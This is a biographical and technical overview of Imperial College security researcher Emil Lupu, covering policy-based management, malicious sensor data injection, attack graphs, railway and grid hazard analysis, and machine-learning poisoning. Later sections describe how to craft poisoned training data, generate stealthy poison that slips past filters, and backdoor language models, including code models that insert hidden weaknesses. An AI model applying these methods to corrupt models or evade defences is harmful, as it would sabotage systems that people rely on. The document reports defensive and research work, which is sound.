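# Emil Lupu: Career and Research in Computer Systems Security

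## Career, posts and public role

Emil Lupu is a computer scientist who works on security, mainly on how to keep a system running after an attacker has broken into part of it. He is Professor of Computer Systems at Imperial College London, where he leads the Resilient Information Systems Security (RISS) group. According to his current staff profile, *Professor Emil Lupu*, he has published more than 200 papers, on subjects from network management and software engineering to AI. He wrote most of them with others.

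The early papers cover distributed systems, in which networked computers work together as one system. Later papers more often cover cyber-physical systems, in which computers also sense and control physical equipment, such as trains or a power grid. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of networked everyday and industrial devices with sensors or controls. These devices tend to be cheap and within strangers' reach, so it is hard to keep attackers out of every one. This is why the group's name refers to resilience, a system's ability to keep operating when an attacker has compromised part of it.

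Since about 2017 Lupu has also worked on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker manipulates part of this data so that the trained model makes errors. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to an already trained model so that the model gets it wrong.

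*The secret of machine learning* (Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) illustrated poisoning with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it offensive messages, it began posting racist and sexist ones itself, and Microsoft shut it down 16 hours after launch. *Securing Machine Learning*, a post the two wrote for the European cybersecurity project CONCORDIA, illustrated evasion with a case from 2019. Researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab had shown that a few small stickers on the road could make Tesla's self-driving software switch into the oncoming lane by changing only what the car's cameras picked up.

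### From doctorate to chair

Lupu did his PhD at Imperial between October 1994 and June 1998. The online bibliography *Emil C. Lupu* gives the thesis title as *A role based framework for distributed systems management*. The idea was already in print in December 1995. In *A Policy Based Role Framework for Access Control*, Lupu, Marriott and colleagues (1995) attached rules to a management position. Some rules set out what the holder may or may not do, others what the holder must or must not do, and all of them apply to whichever managers the organisation assigns to the role. Such a rule is a policy, which governs a choice in a system's behaviour and which administrators can change without rewriting the system.

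One co-author was Morris Sloman, now Emeritus Professor of Distributed Systems Management at Imperial College London. Imperial lists a joint paper by Lupu and Sloman from 2015, twenty years after that first one.

Lupu later became Reader in Adaptive Computing Systems, a rank that SimpleWeb's *Emil Lupu* compares to associate professor in the United States. By then he had co-founded the Symposium on Policies for Distributed Systems and Networks, co-chaired its programme in 2001 and 2004, and served on the editorial boards of several journals on network management. In 2011 and 2012 he advised Imperial's Pro-Rector for Education on special projects about student systems and the student experience.

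Lupu probably became a professor after January 2016, when Imperial still called him "Dr" in its announcement of a large IoT research programme. It was calling him "Professor" by the time it launched the programme's successor. His first title as professor may have kept the subject of his readership, since an older biography, CyBOK's *Emil Lupu*, describes him as professor in adaptive computing.

### Imperial's centres and the national ones

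Lupu has been a Security Science Fellow at Imperial's Institute for Security Science and Technology since October 2011. He was also one of the institute's associate directors during his years as Reader.

From July 2012 to December 2023 he directed Imperial's Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research. The "centre of excellence" title is official recognition from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security. Imperial Consultants' *Cyber Security* describes a team that works on defences for phones, apps, laptops and tablets, and on attacks that reach physical services such as train networks, power companies and manufacturers. The team also builds sensor networks and IoT systems that can keep working after an attacker compromises them, which closely resembles Lupu's own research.

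He co-founded PETRAS, the largest of these ventures, which originated in a 2014 government review. According to CREST's *PETRAS cyber security of the internet of things*, the review stressed the economic importance of the IoT and held that the country would realise this value only if the devices were secure and trustworthy and security did not hinder technical and business development. The government responded with IoTUK, a £40 million programme that funded PETRAS among other projects.

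PETRAS began in January 2016 as a research hub of nine universities, led by University College London. Oxford Internet Institute's *New Internet of Things Research Hub announced* (2016) lists the others as Imperial, Oxford, Warwick, Lancaster, Southampton, Surrey, Edinburgh and Cardiff. The hub also had about 50 partners from business and the public sector. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, contributed £9.8 million. According to Lancaster University (2016), partners added £9.7 million and the universities just over £4 million, for a total of £24 million over three years. This budget covered the whole consortium, which included Lupu's group.

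PETRAS is named for the hub's concerns, which University of Southampton's *PETRAS Internet of Things Research Hub* lists as privacy, ethics, trust, reliability, acceptability and security, so the engineers were to work alongside people who study how the public responds to connected devices. Imperial was technical lead on two of the five research themes. Imperial College London's *New £24 million "Internet of Things" research hub announced* lists Lupu as lead for "Safety and Security" and as deputy director of the hub. When the PETRAS National Centre of Excellence for IoT Systems Cybersecurity replaced the hub, he stayed on as deputy director until 2021.

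Since April 2024, Lupu has been co-director of the Research Institute in Trustworthy Inter-Connected Cyber-Physical Systems (RITICS). According to Imperial College London, RITICS began in 2014, when the government and EPSRC set up several cybersecurity institutes, and was relaunched in 2018 with money from the NCSC and EPSRC. It first focused on threats to industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and utilities, and now covers all critical systems. The Institute for Security Science and Technology coordinates RITICS, which carries out research and offers fellowships. The post suits Lupu because his own group has studied how cyberattacks could cause accidents in train control, small power grids and aviation.

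Lupu has also worked on the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a project to write down the field's established knowledge so that universities and employers can teach from a common base. He served on its executive and project management board from 2017 to 2021 and has sat on its steering board since.

Several biographies of Lupu still list posts that have ended, so accounts of his career conflict. Imperial College London's *Directors and Operations*, for instance, says he leads the Academic Centre and is a deputy at PETRAS. The dates here follow his current staff profile.

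### The research group and its people

RISS grew out of the Policy-Based Autonomous Systems Research group. Lupu led that group when he was a Reader, according to CSaP's *Dr Emil Lupu*, with projects in pervasive computing (small computers built into everyday surroundings), trust and security, and policy-based management. By the time CyBOK described him as a professor, he headed RISS and was interested in the security and resilience of whole systems, including their physical and human sides.

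The change appears gradual from his publications. Through the 2000s Lupu worked mostly with Sloman and Naranker Dulay, another Imperial computer scientist, and the three created the Ponder and Ponder2 policy systems. With Joe Sventek he developed the Self-Managed Cell, a framework for systems that manage themselves. His papers from those years apply such ideas to sensors worn by patients and to teams of unmanned vehicles. The obvious way to attack a system that acts by itself on sensor data is to falsify that data. By 2015 Lupu was publishing on this problem, known as malicious data injection, mainly with Vittorio Illiano.

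Luis Muñoz-González joined the group as a research associate from the University Carlos III of Madrid, where his doctorate was on statistical models. He was interested in both attack graphs, which map the steps an attacker could take through a network, and adversarial machine learning. The first paper on poisoning in Lupu's publication list dates from 2017. Kenneth Co, who has degrees in mathematics and machine learning, joined as a PhD student in April 2018 and worked on single perturbations that fool image models. Javier Carnerero-Cano, also a PhD student, worked on poisoning and how to limit its effects.

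The current membership of RISS is less clear. The group's member page on Imperial College London's website is undated, but it mentions a doctorate finished in 2020 and still lists Lupu as head of the Academic Centre, so it must describe the group at some point between 2020 and the end of 2023, or a little later. The group then had eleven members besides Lupu, including Muñoz-González, Co, Carnerero-Cano, Luca Castiglione, who studied the resilience of industrial plants to cyberattack, and Jukka Soikkeli, who studied how to measure and improve the resilience of partly compromised networks. Some of the students will have left since.

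By 2025, Lupu's security research had begun to use language models. One paper from that year uses a small language model to plan the response to a cyberattack, with a method meant to reduce the model's fabrications. Another presents a large dataset of peer reviews, some written by people and some by AI. A third, on network security rules that adapt, continues Lupu's earlier interest in policies.

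### Statements on AI

Lupu has written about AI for both professional readers and specialists, nearly always with co-authors, so he shares most of the views that follow with them.

In an early example from the policy research, *Decision-making in policy governed human-autonomous systems teams*, Felmlee, Lupu and colleagues (2017) compared the rules that people and machines follow. People can interpret the intent behind a rule and occasionally break it when necessary, whereas an automated system needs rules that define its behaviour completely and without contradiction. The researchers expected AI in machines such as drones to blur this boundary.

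In February 2018 Muñoz-González and Lupu wrote about the security of machine learning in *ITNOW*, the magazine of the British Computer Society. They gave two reasons why evasion works. First, a system may accept inputs quite unlike anything in its training data, and its behaviour on those is hard to predict. Second, training data never cover a task completely, so there are always regions where the model's answers are wrong, and an attacker can look for them. An attacker who doesn't know the system in detail can build a roughly similar model, find inputs that fool it, and expect many of them to fool the real target.

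Their most practical argument was that the usual way of testing a model, by measuring its accuracy on a separate set of examples, is no longer valid when there is a smart adversary. The objection is fair, because a model that does well on ordinary inputs may still fail on the inputs an attacker would pick. Muñoz-González and Lupu wanted a general method for designing secure learning systems, with some guarantee of performance under attack, and called the task "necessary and a priority".

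When the PETRAS national centre launched, Lupu called the combination of IoT and AI "a revolutionary step" in the merging of digital and physical technologies, in Imperial College London's *UK launches National Centre of Excellence for IoT Systems Cybersecurity*. He added that researchers still had issues to address.

The post for CONCORDIA, from 2019 or later, has the strongest language. It warns, in discussing deployed systems such as the Tesla on the road, that the consequences of attacks on machine learning "can be catastrophic in some applications". The post also describes models with backdoors, which perform well in normal use and misbehave only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Muñoz-González and Lupu were then studying programs that use machine learning to detect malware. Unlike someone altering a photograph, an attacker disguising malware has to ensure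 that it still runs and does its damage.

Lupu is one of five authors on *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024), which concerns the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper reports discussions, not experiments, from a working group at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The group set aside the use of language models to write malware, reasoning that the models mostly speed up such work, as they do legitimate programming, and asked instead how someone might attack the models themselves.

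Training a large model is so expensive that developers rely on huge collections of public text, which attackers can read and add to. What attackers add will be a tiny share of the text, so damaging the model in general is difficult, but Debar and colleagues thought attacks aimed at one particular context were feasible. The expense also leads most organisations to adapt a model someone else has trained, often through several rounds, and they may not know who supplied the data at each stage.

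As an example of what could go wrong, they cited Ken Thompson's malicious compiler of 1984, which inserts a hidden weakness into the programs it builds. They suggested that a language model that writes code could do the same, with far more elaborate weaknesses. They admitted that some of the dangers they discussed might be hypothetical, and that no one had yet shown how to control a model's output completely.

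Besides describing attacks, the paper suggests that some of the weaknesses may be inherent in language models. A model has to interpret whatever text its user supplies, so it is hard to see how it could be immune to text written to mislead it. A model that can learn many tasks can also learn a backdoor, which "may be just yet another task". If that is right, developers cannot remove every weakness without making the models less useful. As of December 2024, the authors found little work on defences and called for much more. They also wrote that they remained optimistic about the benefits of language models to society, but they urged caution in using them.

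None of these texts takes a position on catastrophic risk from AI in general. Only the 2024 paper mentions alignment, which it describes as training that attackers may try to bypass.

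## Rules for managing systems, and resilience when parts are compromised

### Keeping rules apart from code

A large organisation's network may contain millions of users, machines and files, and decisions about how to run it keep changing as staff move between jobs, branches open or backups are rescheduled. If programmers write these decisions into each component's software, they must find and rewrite the relevant programs whenever a decision changes. Lupu's early work instead stores the decisions as policies that components read while they run.

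The main product of this work was Ponder, a policy-writing language based on about ten years of research at Imperial. Damianou, Dulay, Lupu and Sloman described it in *The Ponder Policy Specification Language* (2000). They wanted one language because a company-wide rule has to hold in firewalls, operating systems, databases and Java programs, which all control access differently. Ponder's compiler was meant to translate a single rule into the form each one needs. *A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* (Damianou, Bandara and colleagues, 2002), which Lupu also co-wrote, reports that by then it could do so for firewalls, Windows and Java.

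Every Ponder policy has a subject, the person or automated manager that acts. Most also have a target, the thing the subject acts on. An authorisation policy sets out what a subject may or may not do to a target. For example, trainee test engineers may not run performance tests on routers. The target's computer enforces the policy by checking each request as it arrives.

An obligation policy sets out what the subject must do when a particular event occurs. A refrain policy sets out what the subject must not do, even if it has permission, and the subject enforces it. In the Ponder paper's example, test engineers must not disclose results to analysts or developers while testing is in progress. The analysts would probably welcome the results, so their side can't be relied on to refuse them.

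Policies apply to domains, which are groups of objects that work much like folders on a computer. A domain might contain all the routers in one region or all the staff of one department. A new router comes under the right rules as soon as an administrator adds it to the domain, without anyone editing a policy. An object can belong to several domains at once, which is convenient but can lead to contradictions between policies written by different people.

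### When policies conflict

One obligation in the Ponder paper applies when three logins in a row fail under the same user name. The security administrator for that part of the network must disable the account and then log the name.

As an illustration not taken from the paper, suppose the network belongs to a hospital. A second manager realises that anyone could lock out the doctor on call by typing three wrong passwords. The manager puts the emergency accounts in their own domain, inside the domain of all users, and forbids security administrators to disable any account in it. Both rules are sensible, but they conflict after three failed logins on an emergency account, because the first requires security administrators to disable the account and the second forbids it.

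*Conflict analysis for management policies* (Lupu and Sloman, 1997) described a tool for finding such conflicts. A program can detect this kind without understanding the policies, because it only has to check whether two of them overlap in their subjects, targets and actions (Imperial College London, *Modality Conflicts*). In the hospital, both rules have the same subject (the administrator) and action (disabling), and their targets overlap in the emergency accounts.

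Lupu and Sloman published a fuller classification in 1999. In their survey, Damianou and colleagues list its three basic conflicts, which arise when policies

- both permit and forbid an action,
- both require a subject to do something and require it to refrain, or
- require an action that the subject has no authorisation to perform.

The hospital's problem is of the last kind. The test engineers' rule causes no trouble because permission to do something doesn't conflict with a duty to refrain from it.

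Lupu and Sloman considered it neither possible nor desirable to prevent these conflicts by banning overlaps, because emergency accounts are user accounts and many overlaps do no harm. Instead, they used precedence rules to resolve the conflicts that had a clear answer, so that administrators would have fewer to settle by hand.

Several precedence rules are possible. The emergency accounts are safe if prohibitions always take precedence, and also if the more specific policy does, since the emergency domain is smaller than the domain of all users. The two rules give different results when the exception is a permission. Suppose the manager now wants to let administrators disable temporary accounts within the emergency domain. This permission has no effect if prohibitions always take precedence, but it works as intended if the more specific policy does.

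On the other hand, an administrator revoking someone's access wants the prohibition to override any more specific permission. *Precedence*, an undated slide from Imperial College London, describes both needs and reports that the system at the time implemented only the rule favouring specific policies. Giving every policy a priority number can make a distributed system behave inconsistently, because several people write the policies and may assign priorities separately.

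In the hospital, precedence can establish that the prohibition applies, but then nobody disables an account that may be under attack, and someone still has to decide what to do instead. Ponder allows for this, since an obligation can include a clause for what to do if its actions fail, such as alerting the manager.

Other conflicts arise between policies whose actions don't overlap. One policy may let a manager sign cheques and another let the same manager approve payments, which creates an opportunity for fraud although neither policy contradicts the other. Ponder has meta-policies, or policies about policies, to catch these conflicts, but someone must first write down that the combination is unacceptable. Some conflicts arise only in particular states of the running system, and finding them in advance means analysing every possible state.

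Much of this trouble arguably comes from allowing negative authorisations, or prohibitions. If policies could only permit, and the system refused everything else, no policy could forbid what another allows. Damianou and colleagues accepted that negative authorisations can complicate enforcement but kept them because administrators naturally think in terms of both permissions and prohibitions, they sometimes need to suspend a person's access temporarily, and many existing systems, such as Windows NT, already supported prohibitions. These are fairly good practical reasons. Dropping prohibitions would also not have removed every conflict, because a policy could still require an action that no other policy permits.

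### The self-managed cell

Ponder suits organisations with administrators, but a patient who wears a few medical sensors at home has none, and neither the patient nor a nurse is likely to know how to configure a wireless network. The self-managed cell was meant to let such a network run itself. *An Event Service Supporting Autonomic Management of Ubiquitous Systems for e-Health* (Strowes, Badr and colleagues, 2006) describes its three core parts: a discovery service, a policy service and an event bus, which passes each event to the components that have subscribed to it.

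When a new heart-rate sensor comes within range, the discovery service admits it and announces it on the bus, which prompts the policy service to install the policies for that type of device. If the patient's heart rate then crosses a threshold, another event goes out on the bus, and an obligation policy responds, perhaps by raising an alarm or changing the sensor's threshold. Because that change affects what the sensor reports next, the cell is a feedback loop. It runs on a small computer that the patient carries. The researchers expected that such events might one day trigger defibrillators and insulin pumps.

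Because a lost event could mean a missed alarm, the bus must deliver every event exactly once to each subscriber still in the cell, and keep events from the same sender in order. The discovery service tolerates short absences, such as when a nurse carrying a device leaves the room and comes back.

The evidence that this worked was preliminary. Strowes and colleagues ran the event bus on a handheld computer connected to a laptop by USB, with programs simulating the sensors. The bus carried considerably less data than the cable's limit of about 575 kilobytes a second, though it improved when the team replaced an off-the-shelf component with a simpler one of their own. They did not expect this to matter much, since the bus would carry only alarms and management messages, and continuous data such as a heart trace could take another route. But they had tested the three core parts largely separately,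 so the complete loop was still mostly a design. Keoh, Dulay and colleagues later presented an implementation in *Self-Managed Cell* (2008), with early performance measurements, and described how it might manage heart monitoring.

The policy language also changed when Twidle, Dulay and colleagues (2009) presented Ponder2, which can run on anything from a single device to a distributed system and has its own language, PonderTalk, for configuring and controlling it. Cells can range from the sensors on one body to a whole room. According to *Towards supporting interactions between self-managed cells*, larger systems would need many cells to work together because their management can't depend on people or a central controller.

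### Sensors that report false readings

A self-managed cell acts on whatever data its sensors send. If an attacker takes over a patient's heart-rate sensor, the cell's policies may harm the patient even though they run exactly as intended. Illiano's doctorate, supervised by Lupu, was on this kind of attack, known as malicious data injection.

In *Detecting Malicious Data Injections in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Illiano and Lupu (2015) write that attackers can compromise a sensor through malicious software, over its wireless link or by physically tampering with it. Attackers can then fake an event, such as a fire, or hide a real one, which Illiano and Lupu call spoofing and masking respectively.

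The standard defence is to compare sensors with one another. Sensors near the same fire should report related temperatures, so a sensor is suspect if its readings don't fit with those of its neighbours. This becomes much harder when several compromised sensors collude. Suppose five thermometers hang in a burning room where the temperature is 60°C, and a program compares each reading with the average of the other four. If two compromised thermometers report 20°C, each differs from the average of the others by 30 degrees, while the sound ones differ by only 20, so the program flags the right ones. If three compromised thermometers report 20°C, they differ by 20 degrees and the sound ones by 30, so the program flags the sound ones instead.

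Earlier methods assumed that readings follow predictable patterns, but a real event such as a fire breaks those patterns just as an attack does.

*Detecting Malicious Data Injections in Event Detection Wireless Sensor Networks* (Illiano and Lupu, 2015) presents an algorithm that estimates what sensor measurements should be and identifies injected data. The estimation is designed to withstand collusion between several sensors. Illiano and Lupu evaluated the algorithm on three datasets from different sensor networks and found that designing such an algorithm involves trade-offs that depend on the network's purpose. For example, a false alarm about a heart attack has different consequences from a false alarm about an intruder.

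The method later grew into three steps. Detection establishes that someone has tampered with the data, characterisation picks out the sensors that are probably responsible, and diagnosis then works out whether they are under attack or just broken. In *Don't fool me!*, Illiano, Muñoz-González and Lupu based all three steps on the wavelet transform, which separates the slow and rapid changes in a signal and shows when each occurs. They reported a significant improvement over existing methods on both simulated and real measurements.

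Illiano (2018), in *Ensuring the resilience of wireless sensor networks to malicious data injections*, tested his techniques against automated attacks designed to evade detection. This is more demanding than replaying known attacks, because a real attacker would also adapt. He again found that his approach outperformed the alternatives. He also worked out how to measure a network's resilience and design a deployment with a chosen level of it.

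Comparing measurements is not enough when the attacker controls most of the network, because false measurements can then outnumber genuine ones. Illiano therefore added software attestation, which checks that a device is running the software it should be. Attestation is more reliable when compromised software is producing the false data, but it uses more resources, so he combined the two methods. Attestation presumably wouldn't help if someone heated a thermometer with a lighter, since the device's software would still be working correctly. Lupu's later research on poisoning attacks deals with a similar problem, in which the false data are used to train a model.

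### Estimating how far an attacker has got

Defenders can use sensor data to detect that something is wrong, but they also need to know how an intruder might move through the network. Lupu's group worked on Bayesian attack graphs, which add probabilities to ordinary attack graphs. Defenders can use them to estimate how likely an attacker is to reach each point, and revise the estimate when they find evidence of a break-in.

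*Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the approach with a small network, giving the probability that an attacker succeeds in exploiting each weakness. For example, an attacker can break into a server by exploiting a weakness in its file-transfer service, with a probability of 0.8, and then using its remote shell, with a probability of 0.9. Both steps have to work, so the chance of getting in this way is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The attacker can also try a flaw in the server's secure login service, which works with a probability of only 0.1.

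The attacker needs only one of the two routes to succeed. The chance that both fail is (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.252, so the chance that the attacker gets in is 1 − 0.252 = 0.748. It makes sense for the defenders to fix the file-transfer weakness first, because that would reduce the risk to 0.1, while fixing the login flaw would only reduce it to 0.72.

If the defenders discover that someone has broken into the server, the probability that the attacker exploited the file-transfer weakness rises from 0.8 to about 0.97, because a break-in would be unlikely otherwise. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this kind of update dynamic analysis, and it can also be applied to the machines that the attacker may reach from the server.

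The calculation grows very quickly as the graph gets larger. A full table of probabilities for a graph with 40 nodes would need 8,192 gigabytes of memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the full table by using the junction tree algorithm, which groups related nodes and passes results between the groups. It gave exact answers for graphs with hundreds of nodes, which they say correspond to networks of thousands of machines. It worked especially well when the network was divided into clusters, as corporate networks often are.

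A year later, in *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016) computed approximate rather than exact probabilities to make the analysis faster. They used loopy belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly update their probabilities based on each other's. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.

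The input figures are the weaker part of the method, and faster calculation does not make them more accurate. They typically come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public rating of security flaws. The 2015 paper acknowledges that these scores measure a flaw's impact more than the chance that someone exploits it, and recommends using only the component that rates how hard the flaw is to exploit. The model also assumes that all attackers are equally skilled, and it excludes insiders, undiscovered flaws and attackers who trick staff into helping them. The paper's experiments show that the calculation is feasible, but they used artificial graphs, so they can't show whether the probabilities would match real attacks.

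Muñoz-González and colleagues also disagreed with earlier researchers about the starting probability that an attacker is present. Some had set it below 1, to reflect how capable or determined the attacker might be. With a value of 0.7, evidence of a break-in on one route raises the probability of compromise at every other node, including those on unrelated routes. In their 2015 paper, Muñoz-González and colleagues called this misleading and fixed the starting probability at 1. The fixed value is better for defenders who are already tracking an intruder and want to know which way the intruder went. A lower value could be defended for someone who isn't sure there is an attacker at all, since finding one on any route should then make them worry about every route.

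### From break-ins to accidents

In a cyber-physical system, risk depends on the harm an attacker could cause as well as the chance that they reach a computer. Many break-ins at a railway would endanger nobody, but one that let an attacker send two trains onto the same stretch of track could kill people. Since about 2020, Lupu and Luca Castiglione have worked on identifying which break-ins could endanger people, mostly in the kinds of critical systems that RITICS covers.

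*Hazard Driven Threat Modelling for Cyber Physical Systems* (Castiglione and Lupu, 2020) deals with attackers who are already inside the network, perhaps because they stole someone's password. Instead of breaking the equipment, they can send it commands that are legitimate in form but dangerous at that moment. Castiglione's doctoral thesis, *Identifying safety-critical attacks targeting cyber-physical systems*, which Lupu supervised, adds that such commands can have cascading effects, which leave the system open to further attacks.

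*Which Attacks Lead to Hazards?* (Castiglione and Lupu, 2024) combines safety analysis, which identifies dangerous situations, with security analysis, which identifies how attackers get in, for cyber-physical systems in general. Castiglione's thesis, from the same year, presents a method called Cassandra, which automatically derives dangerous sequences of threats and the paths through the system that make them possible. It then estimates the risk and evaluates which security measures would reduce it. He applied it to railway traffic control, a power grid and aircraft electronics, each case more complex and realistic than the last.

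*Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS* (Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu, 2025) presents the most recent version, which combines three existing techniques. STPA-Sec begins with the accidents that engineers want to prevent and works back to the control actions that could cause them. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, including impersonation and data tampering. Formal verification uses software to check whether a mathematical model of the system can reach a forbidden state.

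A simplified railway example, again invented, shows how they could fit together. Engineers use STPA-Sec to identify a dangerous action, such as letting a train enter an occupied section of track. They use STRIDE to think of ways to bring this about, such as tampering with the message that reports the position of the train already there. They then use formal verification to search for sequences of such steps that end with two trains in one section. They can trace each sequence through the railway's actual computers and connections to see where to block it.

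Guerra and colleagues also turn the results into parts of an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe. Operators in safety-critical industries may have to show regulators that their systems stay safe during an attack or after an attacker has compromised part of them. In the paper's example, a railway traffic control system, the generated arguments address whether the railway can keep operating at an acceptable risk during an attack and whether its security measures are adequate.

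Castiglione expects automation to make such analyses less subjective and easier to reproduce. That seems right for the search itself, but people still have to describe the system to the software. If they leave out a maintenance laptop that someone occasionally plugs into the signalling network, the search won't find attacks that go through it, and the assurance case will look stronger than it should.

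## Attacks through training data, and defences against them

PDFRate, an online tool that checks PDF files for malware, lets users report whether its verdict was right. If a tool like this retrains on users' reports, an attacker can keep sending false ones until it starts to pass infected files. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) worked out how an attacker could choose poisoned training examples to do the most damage. Lupu was a co-author, as were Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari. In 2012, Biggio had led the first work to poison support vector machines, a common type of classifier.

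### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

The 2017 paper builds on an existing way of describing attackers. An attacker's goal may be to make a system useless by raising its error rate, to get something past it while it otherwise works normally, or to extract private information. The attack may target particular users or examples, or any user or example.

Earlier poisoning research dealt with two-class classifiers, such as those that separate spam from genuine email, which can get an example wrong in only one way. A classifier for handwritten digits can misread an 8 in nine ways. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore distinguished error-generic attacks, in which the attacker accepts any mistake, from error-specific attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular mistake, such as reading 8s as 3s.

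An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do shows how bad an attack could get. An attacker with limited knowledge may have to collect similar data or, as in evasion attacks, work on a substitute model.

An attacker can change part of the training data, within limits that depend on the application. Attackers often can't choose the labels on their examples, for instance, because someone else assigns them. In the experiments, however, the attacker could choose the labels.

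### Finding the most damaging points

Let *D* be the clean training data, *C* the poisoning points, *V* a separate set of clean validation examples and *w* the model's parameters. The attacker's problem is then

maximise *L*(*V*, *ŵ*) over *C*, where *ŵ* minimises ℒ(*D* ∪ *C*, *w*) over *w*.

The second half is ordinary training, in which the learner picks the parameters that minimise the loss ℒ, a measure of error, on the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker picks the poison to maximise the resulting model's loss *L* on the validation examples. For an error-specific attack, the attacker relabels the validation examples with the desired answers, such as 3 for every 8, and minimises the loss instead.

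The two problems are nested. Changing a poisoning point changes the trained model, which changes the attacker's score. In practice the attacker copies a real example, gives it a wrong label, and repeatedly nudges its features in whichever direction raises *L* fastest. To find that direction, the attacker needs to know how the trained parameters would shift if the point moved slightly.

Earlier methods calculated this shift from the fact that a fully trained model is at a minimum of ℒ, where the slope is zero. They used a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for each of the model's *p* parameters. Computing and inverting it takes time of order *p*³ and memory of order *p*². For a small network with 450,000 parameters, the matrix would have about 200 billion entries. A known shortcut avoids building the matrix, but the learner must still reach the minimum almost exactly, and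 developers usually stop training a neural network well before that.

Back-gradient optimisation, which other researchers had developed for tuning learning algorithms, gets round both problems. It replaces full training with a short run of *T* steps, each of which moves the parameters slightly downhill:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η*∇ℒ(*w*ₜ),

where ∇ℒ is the slope of the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. The attacker then works back from the last step to the first, adding up how the poisoning point influenced each one. Normally this would mean storing all the parameters after every step. The method instead recovers them by retracing the run, adding back what each step subtracted. The number of calculations grows in proportion to *T*, and 60 to 200 steps were enough in the main experiments.

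### What the attack achieved

For spam detection, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained each model on 100 clean emails, represented by which of 54 words they contained, and added up to 20 poisoning points. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rate reached about 30% for two linear models, which classify an email by adding up a weight for each word, and about 25% for a neural network with ten hidden neurons. Results were similar for detecting ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, except that the neural network was no more resistant than the linear models.

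The team also tested whether poisoning points made for one model would harm another. Points made for one linear model did about as much harm to the other, and noticeable but smaller harm to the neural network. Points made for the neural network did much less harm to the linear models. According to the paper, this was the first systematic evidence that poisoning transfers between learning algorithms. However, the attacker in these tests still had the victim's exact training data.

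The digit experiments used logistic regression, a linear model, with 1,000 clean training images. An error-generic attack almost doubled the error rate with less than 6% of the data poisoned, and was far more effective than flipping labels at random. In the error-specific attack, poisoning less than 4% of the data raised the error on the digit 8 from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the model misclassified 8s as 3s. The other digits were largely unaffected, so someone checking only the overall accuracy might have underestimated the problem.

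The paper has deep learning in its title, but its evidence is weakest there. The team attacked a convolutional network, a type suited to images, with over 450,000 parameters. They trained it on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, plus ten poisoning points, just under 1% of the data. The network's error barely rose, while the error of logistic regression under the same conditions went from 2% to 4.3%. Poisoning points made for logistic regression had no effect on the network, and those made for the network were no better against logistic regression than random label flips.

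The experiment showed that the attack could be computed for a deep network, but not that it did much harm. Muñoz-González and colleagues thought deep networks might be more resilient, and named the lack of a fuller test as their main limitation. The result doesn't establish resilience either, since an attack using ten points is very small. However, the poisoned images made for the network looked the same as the originals, so a person checking them would probably notice only the wrong labels.

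### Obvious poison and stealthy poison

The group's later work suggests that the 2017 figures overstate the danger in practice, partly because an attacker who cares only about damage tends to produce very unusual examples. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence in which the defender checks a small set of examples by hand and uses it to filter the rest. For each class, the filter discards any new example that lies unusually far from its neighbours in the checked set.

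They tested this on a linear classifier, using an older attack that also doesn't account for how unusual its poisoning points look. The table gives error rates without poisoning and with poisoning points equal in number to 20% of the clean training set.

| Task | No poison, no filter | Poison, no filter | Poison, with distance-based filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 11.2% | 19.5% | about 11–12% |
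| Telling 1s from 7s | 3.7% | 39.1% | about 7–8% |

Flipping the labels of randomly chosen emails did less damage at first, raising the spam error to 18%, but the filter reduced it only to 14.9%, so the cruder attack did more harm once the defender filtered the data. Paudice and colleagues concluded that researchers should test attacks against the whole process, including filtering, rather than against the learning algorithm alone. Their defence depends entirely on the trusted examples, because an attacker who can poison those can poison the filter.

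A realistic attacker would try to make poisoned data look genuine. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) introduced pGAN, a system that simulates such an attacker. It jointly trains a generator that produces poisoning points, a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from genuine data, and a classifier that represents the victim. The generator's objective is a weighted sum that gives weight *α* to fooling the discriminator and 1 − *α* to harming the classifier, so the generator only imitates genuine data at *α* = 1 and ignores detection at *α* = 0.

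With *α* = 0.1, poisoning 40% of the data raised the error in telling 3s from 5s from 2.5% to more than 12%, despite the defender's filter. The filter rejected a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images, because the generator avoided unusual examples. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that plain label flipping lowers accuracy more than pGAN, but only if there is no defence. pGAN did more damage than label flipping when Muñoz-González and colleagues restricted the flipping to examples that would be harder to detect.

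They also found that poisoning a fixed 20% of the data did less harm as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. They said the 2017 attack needed too much computation to run on the networks and datasets in their main tests, so back-gradient optimisation had only partly solved the problem of scale. They warned that large datasets offer less protection against attacks meant to cause specific errors. In a test with all ten digits and 10,000 training examples, poisoning 4% of the data raised the share of 3s that the classifier read as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly.

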